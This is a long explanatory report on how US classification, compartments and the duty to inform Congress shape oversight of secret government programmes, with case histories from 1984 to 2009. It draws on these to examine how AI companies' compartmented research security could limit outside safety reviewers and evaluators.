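# Cleared oversight of secret government programmes as a precedent for AI companies

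## Clearance, need to know and the problem of overseeing secret work

Cleared oversight is a system in which people outside a secret programme's chain of command are allowed to see its secrets so that they can check its work. These people include members of congressional committees, inspectors general (investigators attached to government departments) and nuclear safety inspectors in the United States, and judges in Britain. Governments appoint them because the public cannot check secret work, and because some of it, such as weapons development or espionage, is dangerous. AI companies have recently begun to hide parts of their research for security reasons, and governments have decades of experience with how such secrecy affects outside checks.

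American classification policy is meant to make it less likely that people or foreign nations obtain government information without authorisation and use it to harm the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The same restrictions also keep that information from journalists, voters and independent scientists, any of whom might have noticed that a programme was unsafe, illegal or not working. From outside, an agency hiding a weapon's weak point from an enemy looks the same as one hiding it from critics, because both say they cannot discuss the matter.

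The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out the US system for classifying national security information, bans officials from classifying anything to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Officials who knowingly or negligently break this rule risk penalties up to removal. The order also encourages people to challenge classifications they think improper, but only if they are authorised holders of the information. Somebody has to read a document to judge whether it was classified for a legitimate reason, so the ban's effectiveness depends on the people with access.

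### One document on its way to an overseer

Suppose an engineer at a defence agency writes a twelve-page report on a new drone. The drone carries a small charge meant to destroy it if it comes down in enemy territory, but the charge failed in two of nine tests.

The report first needs a classification. The order sets three levels according to the harm that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. One category covers the vulnerabilities of systems, so the two failed tests legitimately qualify, because an enemy who knew about them might hope to collect a drone intact. The engineer need not decide any of this herself. A limited number of officials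 may classify information for the first time, and other staff apply those decisions to new documents, often using written guides. The report is marked Secret, as it would be if the programme manager's only concern had been his own reputation.

A colleague who wants to read the report needs a clearance, an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough for secrets of a given level. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* (1996) requires a background investigation for this and a finding that access is "clearly consistent" with national security interests. He must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that his duties require him to see the report. Whoever holds the report must check all three before handing it over.

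Who applies the need-to-know rule matters a great deal to an overseer. The order defines need to know as a determination "within the executive branch", which also runs the drone programme. Even an outsider with the necessary clearance depends on that branch to agree that her job requires the report. The Congressional Research Service (2022) points out that the Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress may constrain the executive's power here.

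Suppose the agency then decides that ordinary handling is too loose for the drone and moves the work into a compartment. A compartment is a body of secret work open only to people on a named list, whatever clearance others hold. The order's version is the special access programme. Unless the President authorises someone else, only six senior officials (among them the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence) or their principal deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level will not protect it. They must keep the number of programmes to an absolute minimum and review each one every year. Someone added to the list is said to be "read in". A general with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list cannot open the engineer's report, even though it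 is marked one level lower.

The last person is the overseer, say an inspector from outside the agency, who has the clearance and has signed the agreement. She still needs someone to accept that her duties cover the drone and to read her in. Before she can ask for either, she has to find out that the drone exists, and the people best placed to tell her are the ones whose tests failed.

### Two forms of access, and the clause that limits them

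Laws on cleared oversight address the inspector's difficulty in two basic ways. They can require the overseen body to tell the overseer things without being asked (a duty to inform), and they can give the overseer access to records, people and places on her own initiative (a right to inspect).

The order contains small examples of a duty to inform and a right to inspect, both serving the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives that checks how agencies handle classification. An agency head must notify the office's director when staff have wrongly disclosed a secret, wrongly classified something, or created a special access programme against the rules. The director may also carry out on-site reviews and require reports, information and other cooperation from each agency.

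A duty to inform and a right to inspect can each make up for a weakness in the other. Under a duty to inform, the inspector receives the drone report only if someone in the agency recognises that the duty covers it and is willing to act. Under a right to inspect, she can demand every test report the programme has produced, but only if she knows the programme exists. An overseer with both can use what the agency volunteers to decide where to look, and use what she finds to check whether the agency volunteered enough.

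Many such rights come with a denial clause, which lets the overseen body, or its minister, refuse access on stated grounds. Under the Oversight Office's clause, an agency may recommend that the President refuse access to a category of secrets if access would pose "an exceptional national security risk". The agency has 60 days to send its written justification. The clause sets no deadline for the President's answer, and the office gets nothing while the question is open. A separate provision lets an agency head open a special access programme only to the office's director and one other employee, or, if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive, to the director alone. One or two people can still inspect a programme, but it is hard to see how they could audit a large one without staff.

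### Six kinds of evasion

Evasion is any act that leaves an overseer without information it has a legal right to, or without the means to use that right. It takes six main forms.

- No notice: the agency never tells the overseer about the work.
- Late notice: the agency tells the overseer once an objection can no longer change the outcome.
- Relabelling: the agency describes the activity as something to which the duty to inform does not apply.
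- Narrowing who is told: the agency informs one or two people where the law entitles a larger group to know.
- False or incomplete statements: the agency answers the question, and the answer is wrong or omits what matters.
- Weakening the overseer: the government cuts the overseer's budget, leaves its posts vacant or dismisses the person asking questions.

Under this definition, an agency can evade oversight in good faith. A lawyer who sincerely reads a duty to inform too narrowly leaves the inspector just as ignorant of the drone as one who does it on purpose. But an agency that uses a denial clause within its terms has not evaded oversight, because the law never entitled the overseer to what the clause withholds. Much of the argument over particular cases is about whether the agency evaded oversight or lawfully withheld information.

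The six also differ in how easily an overseer can detect them. An overseer can see when notice is late, and a vacancy or dismissal is often public. An incomplete statement may come to light when a second document contradicts it. If an agency gives no notice at all, the overseer has nothing to compare, and discovery usually depends on a leak, an accident or an inspector happening to look in the right place.

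### Why AI companies now face the problem

An AI company has two kinds of secret that a thief would want: model weights and algorithmic insights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them, and has the computers, can run the model. Algorithmic insights, as the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them, are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Insights are spread across code, chat messages, slides and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, so protecting them means limiting who learns them. OpenAI already does this to some extent. SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, described a system of "tenting" for its internal projects,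 and according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only staff who have been formally "read in" can see or discuss a tented project. AI companies are also recruiting more people to counter insider threats. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites counts of this recruitment by the data firm Revelio Labs, which rose from 14 in 2025 to 33 in 2026 at Anthropic and from 9 to 22 at OpenAI. After an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can see, as DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026).

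The secret work inside AI companies may be dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Outsiders already struggle to tell whether a company is protecting sensitive information or hiding problems. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for violating policies on sensitive information. One of the three wrote that they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Another said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI gave no further details, so the public record in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) fits either account.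 Some companies do let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access like an employee's. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one such arrangement. But even employees do not see everything. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. They expect the leading company to become more opaque as AI speeds up its research.

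### What compartments protect, and what they cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. They based the levels on a literature scan and the judgments of 20 experts, who helped rate 44 routes of attack. Most of the experts came from security; only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, and only one listed AI safety. The levels describe what protection against a given attacker would take, and each company decides how much protection it needs.

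| Level | Attacker it should stop | Compartments | Burden on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | None | Minimal |
| 2 | Lone professionals with up to $10,000 | Informal need to know | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million; insiders | Named lists, codewords, logged transfers | Noticeable: staff monitoring, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Heavy: travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
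| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Severe: no remote work on insights, possibly living on site |

Compartments limit how much a company loses to spying. A spy who gets into one team's systems, or a recruit who takes a foreign government's money, obtains only part of what the company knows. Compartments also hinder collaboration, especially at the highest level, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. City AM reported that tenting had frustrated some OpenAI teams and slowed joint work. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply over whether the strictest measures are worthwhile, although both sides generally accepted that the security need was real and the drawbacks were serious.

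The report illustrates the levels with Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who works on training data and needs to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe. At level 1 she opens that team's repository and reads the whole recipe. At level 2 her manager asks the team lead, who sends a summary. At level 3 someone inside the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two compartments. Level 4 adds a second approval and a hidden marker that would trace a leaked copy back to her. At level 5 she does not know who works in the other compartment. Administrators who cannot see the technical content pass on her request, a security officer reviews the reply, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule.

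A safety reviewer without special standing would presumably be treated the same way as Dr Chen. From level 3 upwards, she would read summaries written by the people whose work she was reviewing. To review the whole company, she would have to request material from many compartments, which is the pattern of insider behaviour the monitoring is designed to detect. Whistleblowers are protected from level 2 upwards, so an employee who sees something wrong would have a channel for reporting it. But at level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments may not have access to any other compartment at the same time, so a reviewer bound by that rule could not compare different compartments' accounts.

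## The duty to inform Congress, and when only eight members are told

Since 1974, American presidents have had a legal duty to tell Congress about covert action. Congress has rewritten the law several times, mostly after learning that the executive branch had told it something important too late or not at all. The current rules are in title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 3091 sets out a general duty to inform the House and Senate intelligence committees, section 3092 applies it to most intelligence work, and section 3093 adds stricter rules for covert action.

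### The general duty

Section 3091 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015), makes the President responsible for keeping both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The President must also report illegal activity promptly, but does not need the committees' approval to begin an intelligence activity. *Informing Congress of Intelligence Activities* (2009), a Belfer Center memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, says the quoted phrase draws on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and that Congress takes it to mean agencies should volunteer complete, timely and detailed accounts.

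Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts a matching duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies. They must report significant failures as well as plans, and hand over any material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. The committees are therefore entitled to be informed and have part of a right to inspect. They can demand documents, but these sections give them no right to enter an agency and examine its work directly.

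A 2017 directive lets the agency concerned decide which activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The agency generally has 14 days to notify Congress after it makes a final decision that an activity is reportable, so taking a long time to decide does not breach the deadline. A general duty to report may also fail to produce the specific notice that committees want. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), five Republican senators complained that Avril Haines, Director of National Intelligence under President Biden, had not told Congress about any adjustments to intelligence support for Israel after the October 2023 Hamas attacks. The committee's bill would specifically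 require notice of such changes.

Congress has also dealt with part of the drone inspector's problem, which was that she could not ask to be read into a programme she had never heard of. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, which dates from 2022, bars an intelligence agency from creating a compartment in a controlled access programme until it has notified the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the party leaders in both chambers. The agency must also send them a list of its active compartments every year. It may not spend intelligence funds on a compartment created since December 2024 until it has given the notice.

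### The finding that authorises a covert action

Covert action is government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Secretly paying a newspaper to attack its country's foreign minister is covert action, but tapping the minister's telephone is not, because the purpose of the tap is to gather intelligence.

Section 3093, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, bars the President from authorising a covert action without a finding, a signed document in which he determines that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and specify whether the plan involves outsiders, such as a foreign militia. If there is no time to write a finding, the President's decision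 must be recorded when he makes it and turned into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

The President must report the finding to both committees in writing, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. The law sets no minimum interval between notice and action, so the committees might have weeks to raise objections or only hours. Because some findings cover years of activity, the President must also notify the committees of any significant change or new undertaking. In judging what is significant, he must consider the risk to life, the cost, and the damage that exposure would do to diplomatic relations.

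### Limited notice and late notice

The President may restrict a finding to a small group if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The group is the so-called Gang of Eight:

- the chair and the ranking minority member of the House intelligence committee
- the chair and the ranking minority member of the Senate intelligence committee
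- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority leader and the minority leader of the Senate

The president may also include other congressional leaders. Seventeen senators voted on the Senate committee's bill in May 2026. If the president had given a limited notice that month, he would have had to inform only two of them.

When the President limits notice to eight members, he must give written reasons. He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms, consistent with his reasons for restricting it. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all members of the committees or send the eight a new statement explaining why the limit is still essential. Each new statement starts another 180 days. The law does not cap the number of renewals, so a President can keep a finding from most committee members indefinitely.

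The law also requires a President who tells nobody in advance to fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) points out an odd consequence, which is that a President who tells the eight beforehand may go months without informing the full committees, while one who tells nobody beforehand apparently has to inform them afterwards. The meaning of "timely" is disputed. Rosenbach and Peritz report that Congress generally reads it as two days and that past presidents have waited longer.

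### The clause on sources and methods

Agencies must give the committees information only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive intelligence sources and methods, such as an informant's identity, and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" from unauthorised disclosure. This condition applies to the duties to keep the committees informed and to answer their requests. The separate rule that the President must report findings does not include it.

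An agency can use this wording as a denial clause, though it is much vaguer than the one the Information Security Oversight Office faces, requiring no written justification and setting no deadline. Section 3091 limits it somewhat by barring agencies from withholding information on the ground that giving it to the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. The congressional report on the 1980 law accepted that, in extremely rare circumstances, agencies might decide not to pass on certain sensitive aspects of an operation. Officials have since made narrower claims for the clause. When the Senate was considering James Clapper for Director of National Intelligence, he wrote that it gave the director some latitude over how to inform the committees but not over whether to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013).

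Clapper was defending the Gang of Four, which consists of the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees, without the party leaders. Agencies brief these four, usually orally, on especially sensitive work that is not covert action, such as a new way of intercepting communications. No statute provides for this, and neither committee's rules mention it. The practice is older than the committees, and their leaders have generally accepted it. Because it rests on custom, the four get none of the safeguards that section 3093 gives the eight. The agency does not have to give them written reasons for restricting the briefing, and no review of the restriction is required after 180 days. Some critics consider the practice unlawful because no statute authorises it.

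No statute appears to bar either the four or the eight from telling their colleagues. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee in the late 1970s, recalled that he and its senior Republican, Barry Goldwater, kept some restricted briefings to themselves and shared others with the whole committee.

### Military activities

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities and routine support for them. No statute defines these activities, but the congressional report on the 1991 law described them as activities under a US military commander, connected with current or anticipated hostilities, where the United States will acknowledge its role in the overall operation. Individual parts may still be secret, and the armed forces may even hide American involvement in them. Some support for military plans is not exempt. The Senate committee wrote in 1990 that recruiting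 or training foreigners to support a possible operation would still need a finding.

The military reports to the armed services and appropriations committees instead, often afterwards. This gives an administration a reason to label operations as military, and some members of Congress think the Pentagon has stretched that label. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Defense Department described secret intelligence gathering as preparation for military operations that were theoretical and distant. But Congress itself widened the exclusion in 2018, when it classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities after the Defense Department had struggled for years to get them approved.

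### One operation, notified in three ways

Suppose the President wants to capture an arms dealer who supplies missiles to a hostile militia. The dealer lives in a coastal town in a third country, and a team of twenty could reach him by boat.

In the first version, the CIA runs the raid and the United States intends never to admit its role. The President signs a finding on Monday, every member of both intelligence committees can read it on Tuesday, and the team leaves on Thursday. A member might ask what the legal basis is, or what the team will do if the local police arrive. If most of either committee thinks the plan is reckless, its chair can tell the President, but he can still go ahead.

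In the second version, the raid is the same, but the President decides that a leak could get the team killed. He reports the finding to only the eight members on Tuesday, with his reasons in writing. Everybody else on the committees learns that a restricted finding exists and gets a general description, perhaps that it concerns weapons smuggling. The member who would have asked about the police does not know about the town, the boat or the team. By the time the 180-day review is due, the dealer has been in custody for almost six months.

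In the third version, the President gives the job to special forces under a military commander, as part of preparations for open hostilities with the militia, and plans to announce the capture the next morning. The Secretary of Defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after the raid. The President makes no finding, and section 3093 does not require him to tell the intelligence committees anything, though a few of their members also sit on the defence committees and would learn of the raid there. The War Powers Resolution requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but not to disclose a finding or the other details required by section 3093.

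The twenty people in the boat face much the same dangers each time, but the executive branch decides who commands them, whether the government means to admit its role, and how widely the President shares the plan. American policy towards Venezuela has recently involved both routes. President Trump confirmed in October 2025 that he had authorised covert action there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). WLRN (2025) reported that the authority would let the CIA act alone or alongside a larger military operation. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael Glennon, a law professor, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Jacobson, 2026) that the raid could not fit the legal definition of covert action.

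### How the rules developed

Each layer of these rules responded to a failure of the earlier ones. Until 1974 a President could approve a covert action without leaving a record, and deny knowledge of it if it came to light. After disclosures about CIA activity in Chile, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the President had found it important to national security. He also had to describe the operation to the appropriate committees. The intelligence scholar Loch Johnson argues in *National security intelligence in a democratic framework* that this ended "plausible deniability", because a paper trail now led to the President. CIA officials were uneasy, and noted in the agency's *Covert Action Reporting to the Congress* that one could argue the amendment intruded on powers the President did not share with Congress.

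A few weeks later the Senate set up the Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church, to investigate the intelligence agencies. Congressional investigations in the mid-1970s documented a pattern of misconduct, and in response Congress created permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House in 1977. Eight committees were now entitled to notice of covert action. L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general, called the notification process "haphazard and chaotic" in testimony posted on the Federation of American Scientists website. He said that committees rarely followed up what they heard, and that having to tell so many of them discouraged the CIA from covert action altogether.

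In April 1980 President Carter sent a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees, because he feared a leak. The committees heard about it only after it had failed. Bayh was furious, but he proposed as a compromise that future presidents could tell a handful of members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Later that year Congress cut the number of committees entitled to notice to two and created the Gang of Eight. The law's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should hear, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' published rules do not appear to contain such procedures.

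The 1991 amendments followed the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration concealed arms sales to Iran from Congress. *Intelligence Oversight*, by Conner, records that the amendments repealed Hughes-Ryan, required written findings and gave covert action its first statutory definition. President George H.W. Bush had blocked an earlier version. In a memorandum at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), he objected that its definition covered any American request to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action. Congress dropped that language but never settled what "timely" notice meant. In his signing statement, also at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), Bush wrote that the new provision did not substantively change existing law, and that he would follow the approach he had already described to two senators.

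Congress last made major changes to these rules in 2010. The House committee wanted to end the President's power to limit notice and let the committees set the procedures. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress instead adopted the Senate's milder changes, which require written reasons for limiting notice, a general description for all committee members and a review after 180 days. Presidents kept control over who hears first, but they could no longer restrict access to a finding without the rest of the committee knowing it existed.

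### The dispute over limited notice

The executive's main argument for telling only eight members is the danger to people in the field. After the Iran rescue attempt, a senior Republican on the Senate committee sided with Carter: "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." During his confirmation as CIA director, Leon Panetta wrote that it might be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk. Supporters add that the eight are well placed to act on what they hear, since they can take concerns straight to the President and seek to cut off funds. Bayh's argument also still has force, because telling eight people is an improvement if the President would otherwise tell nobody.

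Critics reply that briefing eight members on a secret programme does not necessarily enable them to oversee it. They say members in these briefings cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, said that under President George W. Bush he could not bring legal counsel or subject experts to restricted briefings, and that the administration and the agencies "called the shots". Some members also denied having had a real chance to object to what they heard.

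According to members of Congress cited by the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch insisted on whatever procedures exist for restricting staff and discussion. Section 3093 does not impose these restrictions. A President could therefore limit a finding to the eight members and still let each of them bring a cleared lawyer, though a few more people would then know about it.

The case for secrecy is also much stronger for a single raid than for a programme that runs for years. A raid is most vulnerable in the days before it happens, and a staff lawyer may have little to analyse beyond the plan itself. A long programme raises legal and technical questions that a party leader is unlikely to answer alone, and the danger of a leak has to be weighed against a much longer period without proper scrutiny. The negotiators who settled the final bill in 1991 wrote that limited notice was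 for covert actions so sensitive, or so risky to life, that as few people as possible should know about them. They expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own staff just as tightly. The eight can therefore test the case for limited notice by asking how many people already know about a programme. If hundreds of officials and contractors do, it is hard to argue that telling a few dozen more members of Congress would endanger it.

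Nobody outside government can say how often presidents have met that standard. The Congressional Research Service found the historical record unclear even on whether presidents had given the required reasons, or whether the eight members had ever decided to inform the full committees. The President must record which members received each finding and when, but the executive branch keeps that record.

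## How Congress has been kept uninformed, 1984 to 2026

Most public evidence about the duty to inform Congress comes from cases where an administration failed to meet it and was found out. In the cases known since 1980, the full intelligence committees learned the truth after delays of about three months to almost eight years. In several more recent disputes, under the second Trump administration, it is less clear that anyone broke the law.

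### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours, 1984

In the early 1980s the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence watched the programme closely. In 1983 it refused to approve more money until the administration explained its aims in a new finding. Officials revised a draft that members considered too broad, and President Reagan signed the finding that September. The committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1985) describes this consultation, and then how the CIA helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours without telling the committee.

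The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required agencies to notify the congressional intelligence committees before any significant intelligence activity. A related provision counted every CIA operation abroad as significant unless its only purpose was to gather intelligence, so the mining of Nicaragua's harbours plainly qualified. The mining started in early January 1984, and the CIA told the House committee on 31 January. It didn't tell the Senate committee until 8 March, after twice asking for a delay, according to a staff member's account in The New York Times (1984). That meeting lasted two hours, and only one sentence was about the mining. Officials said much the same thing again on 13 March.

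Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, missed it. In early April he was arguing on the Senate floor for another $21 million for the Contras when a member of his committee said the president had approved the mining. Goldwater denied it, and found out the next day that it was true. In *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter* (1984), he complained to William Casey, the CIA director, that he had been forced to apologise to his committee's members while his counterpart in the House had known all along.

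Casey told CIA staff on 12 April that the agency had obeyed both the letter and the spirit of the law. His officials had mentioned the mining to the committee, and one of its members, Senator Jake Garn, disputed that Casey had failed to notify it. But the notice was incomplete and came two months after the mining began, and neither Goldwater nor his Democratic vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, recognised it as notice. Moynihan announced that he would resign the vice chairmanship, but stayed after Casey apologised on 26 April and agreed that the committee had not received adequate or timely information.

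The Senate voted 84 to 12 for a resolution against spending money on the mining, and in October Congress suspended funding for the whole Contra programme until the following February. Casey also signed an agreement with the committee, which *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's history of its dealings with Congress, calls the Casey Accords. Under it, each finding would come with a "scope paper" setting out the planned activities and their risks. The CIA would also report new activities under an existing finding if they were politically sensitive or had gone to the president for approval. It had made no such commitment when it carried out the mining under a finding that the committee had already seen.

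### The Iran finding, 1986

In June 1986 Casey signed another agreement with the Senate committee, promising to make every reasonable effort to tell it about findings as soon as practicable. By then he had been keeping a finding from the committee for five months on the president's orders.

Reagan had signed that finding on 17 January. It authorised the CIA to help supply arms to Iranians the administration considered moderates, partly to free American hostages in Beirut. The White House released the text a year later, and it appears in the Associated Press' *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987). The finding directs Casey "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until Reagan decided otherwise. A CIA staff lawyer's first draft had contained the standard instruction to report to the committees. On 3 January Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel, bracketed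 that instruction and wrote its opposite above it.

The law already required a president who gave no advance notice to give "timely" notice afterwards, but ten months went by without any. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales, and on 21 November Casey testified to both committees. He denied that the CIA had known what the shipments contained, and suggested that earlier notice might have infringed the president's constitutional powers. Four days later the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the Contras, despite a congressional ban on such help.

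Congress received no notice in this case, but the executive branch never conceded that this was illegal. The Justice Department issued an opinion that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell the committees. According to the CIA's history, members may have disagreed about what "timely" meant, but they all agreed that this notice was not timely. A new CIA director, William Webster, later disciplined several officers for deliberately withholding from the committees what they knew about private supplies to the Contras, and dismissed two others for improper activities on the Contras' behalf.

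Congressional investigators wanted a rule requiring that the committees be told of every finding within 48 hours. Two administrations refused, and under the 1991 compromise the statute still required only "timely" notice. The negotiators' report recorded a presidential commitment to give notice "within a few days", unless the president claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Robert Gates, nominated that year to run the CIA, told senators he would consider resigning if a president withheld notice for more than a few days. That would have been a stronger safeguard than the report's wording, but it depended on who was director.

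Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the arms sales, also testified that he and Casey had planned to use the profits to fund a private organisation that would carry out covert actions without involving Congress. Casey had died by then, and nobody could corroborate this. Such an organisation would have escaped both the committees' control of the budget and their right to be notified of covert actions.

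### An inadvertent failure in Guatemala, 1991 to 1995

Some failures to inform Congress did not begin with a decision to hide something. In 1991 the CIA learned of an allegation that one of its informants in the Guatemalan military had been involved in the 1990 death of an American citizen. Over the next four years it had several opportunities to tell the intelligence committees and took none of them. The allegation came out in 1995 only because the American wife of a missing guerrilla leader told the committees she suspected a CIA role in his disappearance, and the Senate committee investigated.

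Investigators found no evidence that the informant had taken part in either case. The committees still considered the silence a breach of the duty to keep them fully and currently informed. A White House oversight board agreed, but thought the failure was inadvertent. The CIA disciplined 12 employees and forced two of them to retire.

Before 1996, the CIA relied on someone noticing that an operation was unusual and thinking to tell Congress. That year it required each part of the agency to review its operations regularly for matters the congressional committees should hear about, and to send the director the results in writing. According to the CIA's history, far more notices went to Congress after this than ever before. The notices also protected the agency, because it had a record of what it had told the committees. John Moseman, who had run its congressional office, said this meant the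 committees could no longer claim they had never heard of something.

### Warrantless surveillance, from 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications between the United States and other countries without court approval if it believed al-Qaeda was involved. The law governing such surveillance normally required a judge's approval.

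The administration first briefed Congress on 25 October 2001, and included only the Gang of Four, the leaders of the two intelligence committees. At the start of the programme, Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, had briefed 80 to 90 people on what the president had authorised. The 1991 negotiators' standard was that access inside the executive should be limited as tightly as access in Congress, and by that standard four members was very few.

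Lawmakers had received 17 briefings on the programme by December 2005, when the press revealed it. Five months later the Director of National Intelligence declassified a list of 30 briefings. According to Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director*, the list showed 31 lawmakers attending a combined 95 times. Nancy Pelosi attended four briefings between October 2001 and June 2002, then none until 2004, although by then she led the House Democrats and was one of the Gang of Eight.

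The full intelligence committees received their first briefing on the NSA surveillance programme on 17 May 2006, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*. Bush had nominated Hayden to run the CIA, and the Senate committee was due to question him the next day. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, insisted that all its members needed to understand the programme first, according to his press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee to be Briefed*. The White House needed members' votes, so it admitted those who had been left out of the briefings for more than four years.

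The law probably did not allow the restriction. Only a covert action can be reported to the Gang of Eight instead of the full committees. Before they were confirmed in 2009 as Director of National Intelligence and CIA director, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta both wrote that the surveillance was not a covert action, according to Secrecy News (2009), a newsletter on government secrecy. Neither had yet seen the classified record. If they were right, the administration could rely only on the vague clause about protecting sources and methods to justify narrowing who was told.

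Accounts also differ about what the few briefed members learned. In March 2004 senior Justice Department lawyers refused to support parts of the programme that they thought had no legal basis. On 10 March the White House called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said the consensus among the eight was to continue the programme. Pelosi and two Democratic senators who attended denied there was any consensus. The CIA's system of written notices would have made it easier to establish what officials told the members, but not how the members replied.

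HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* reports another disagreement, over how much Congress was told about the Bush administration's surveillance. Jane Harman, formerly the senior Democrat on the House committee, said she had asked Gonzales whether the government had any other undisclosed intelligence activities, and that he had looked her in the eye and said no. The surveillance that Bush acknowledged was one part of a larger programme. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Gonzales's 2007 testimony had misled people who did not know about the programme, but that he had not intended to mislead Congress. Hayden said that top members of Congress had been well informed throughout and that none of them had ever suggested stopping the programme.

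### CIA interrogation, from 2002

The CIA began waterboarding a prisoner in August 2002, as part of a secret programme to detain and interrogate suspected members of al-Qaeda. It briefed the Gang of Four that September. It did not brief most of their colleagues on the programme until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly announced it and ten months after newspapers had reported on the CIA's secret prisons.

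Whether the law permitted limited notice again depends on whether the programme was a covert action. Blair wrote that the interrogation programme was not one and that the Gang of Eight procedure should not have applied. Hayden, by then a former CIA director, said that it had begun as one. Secrecy News described the contradiction as unresolved. The CIA followed custom in its September 2002 briefings, which seem to have been inadequate on either view. If the programme was a covert action, the CIA should have briefed the party leaders as well, and should have briefed all eight members before the interrogations started. If it was not, the CIA had a duty to inform the full committees.

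The four did not agree on what they had heard. Pelosi said in 2009 that officials had told her waterboarding was legal, but not that they were already using it. Porter Goss, the Republican at the same briefing, remembered it differently. The Senate committee later studied the programme at length, but in 2002 its two leaders had no staff investigation to check what the CIA told them.

### The programme Panetta disclosed, 2009

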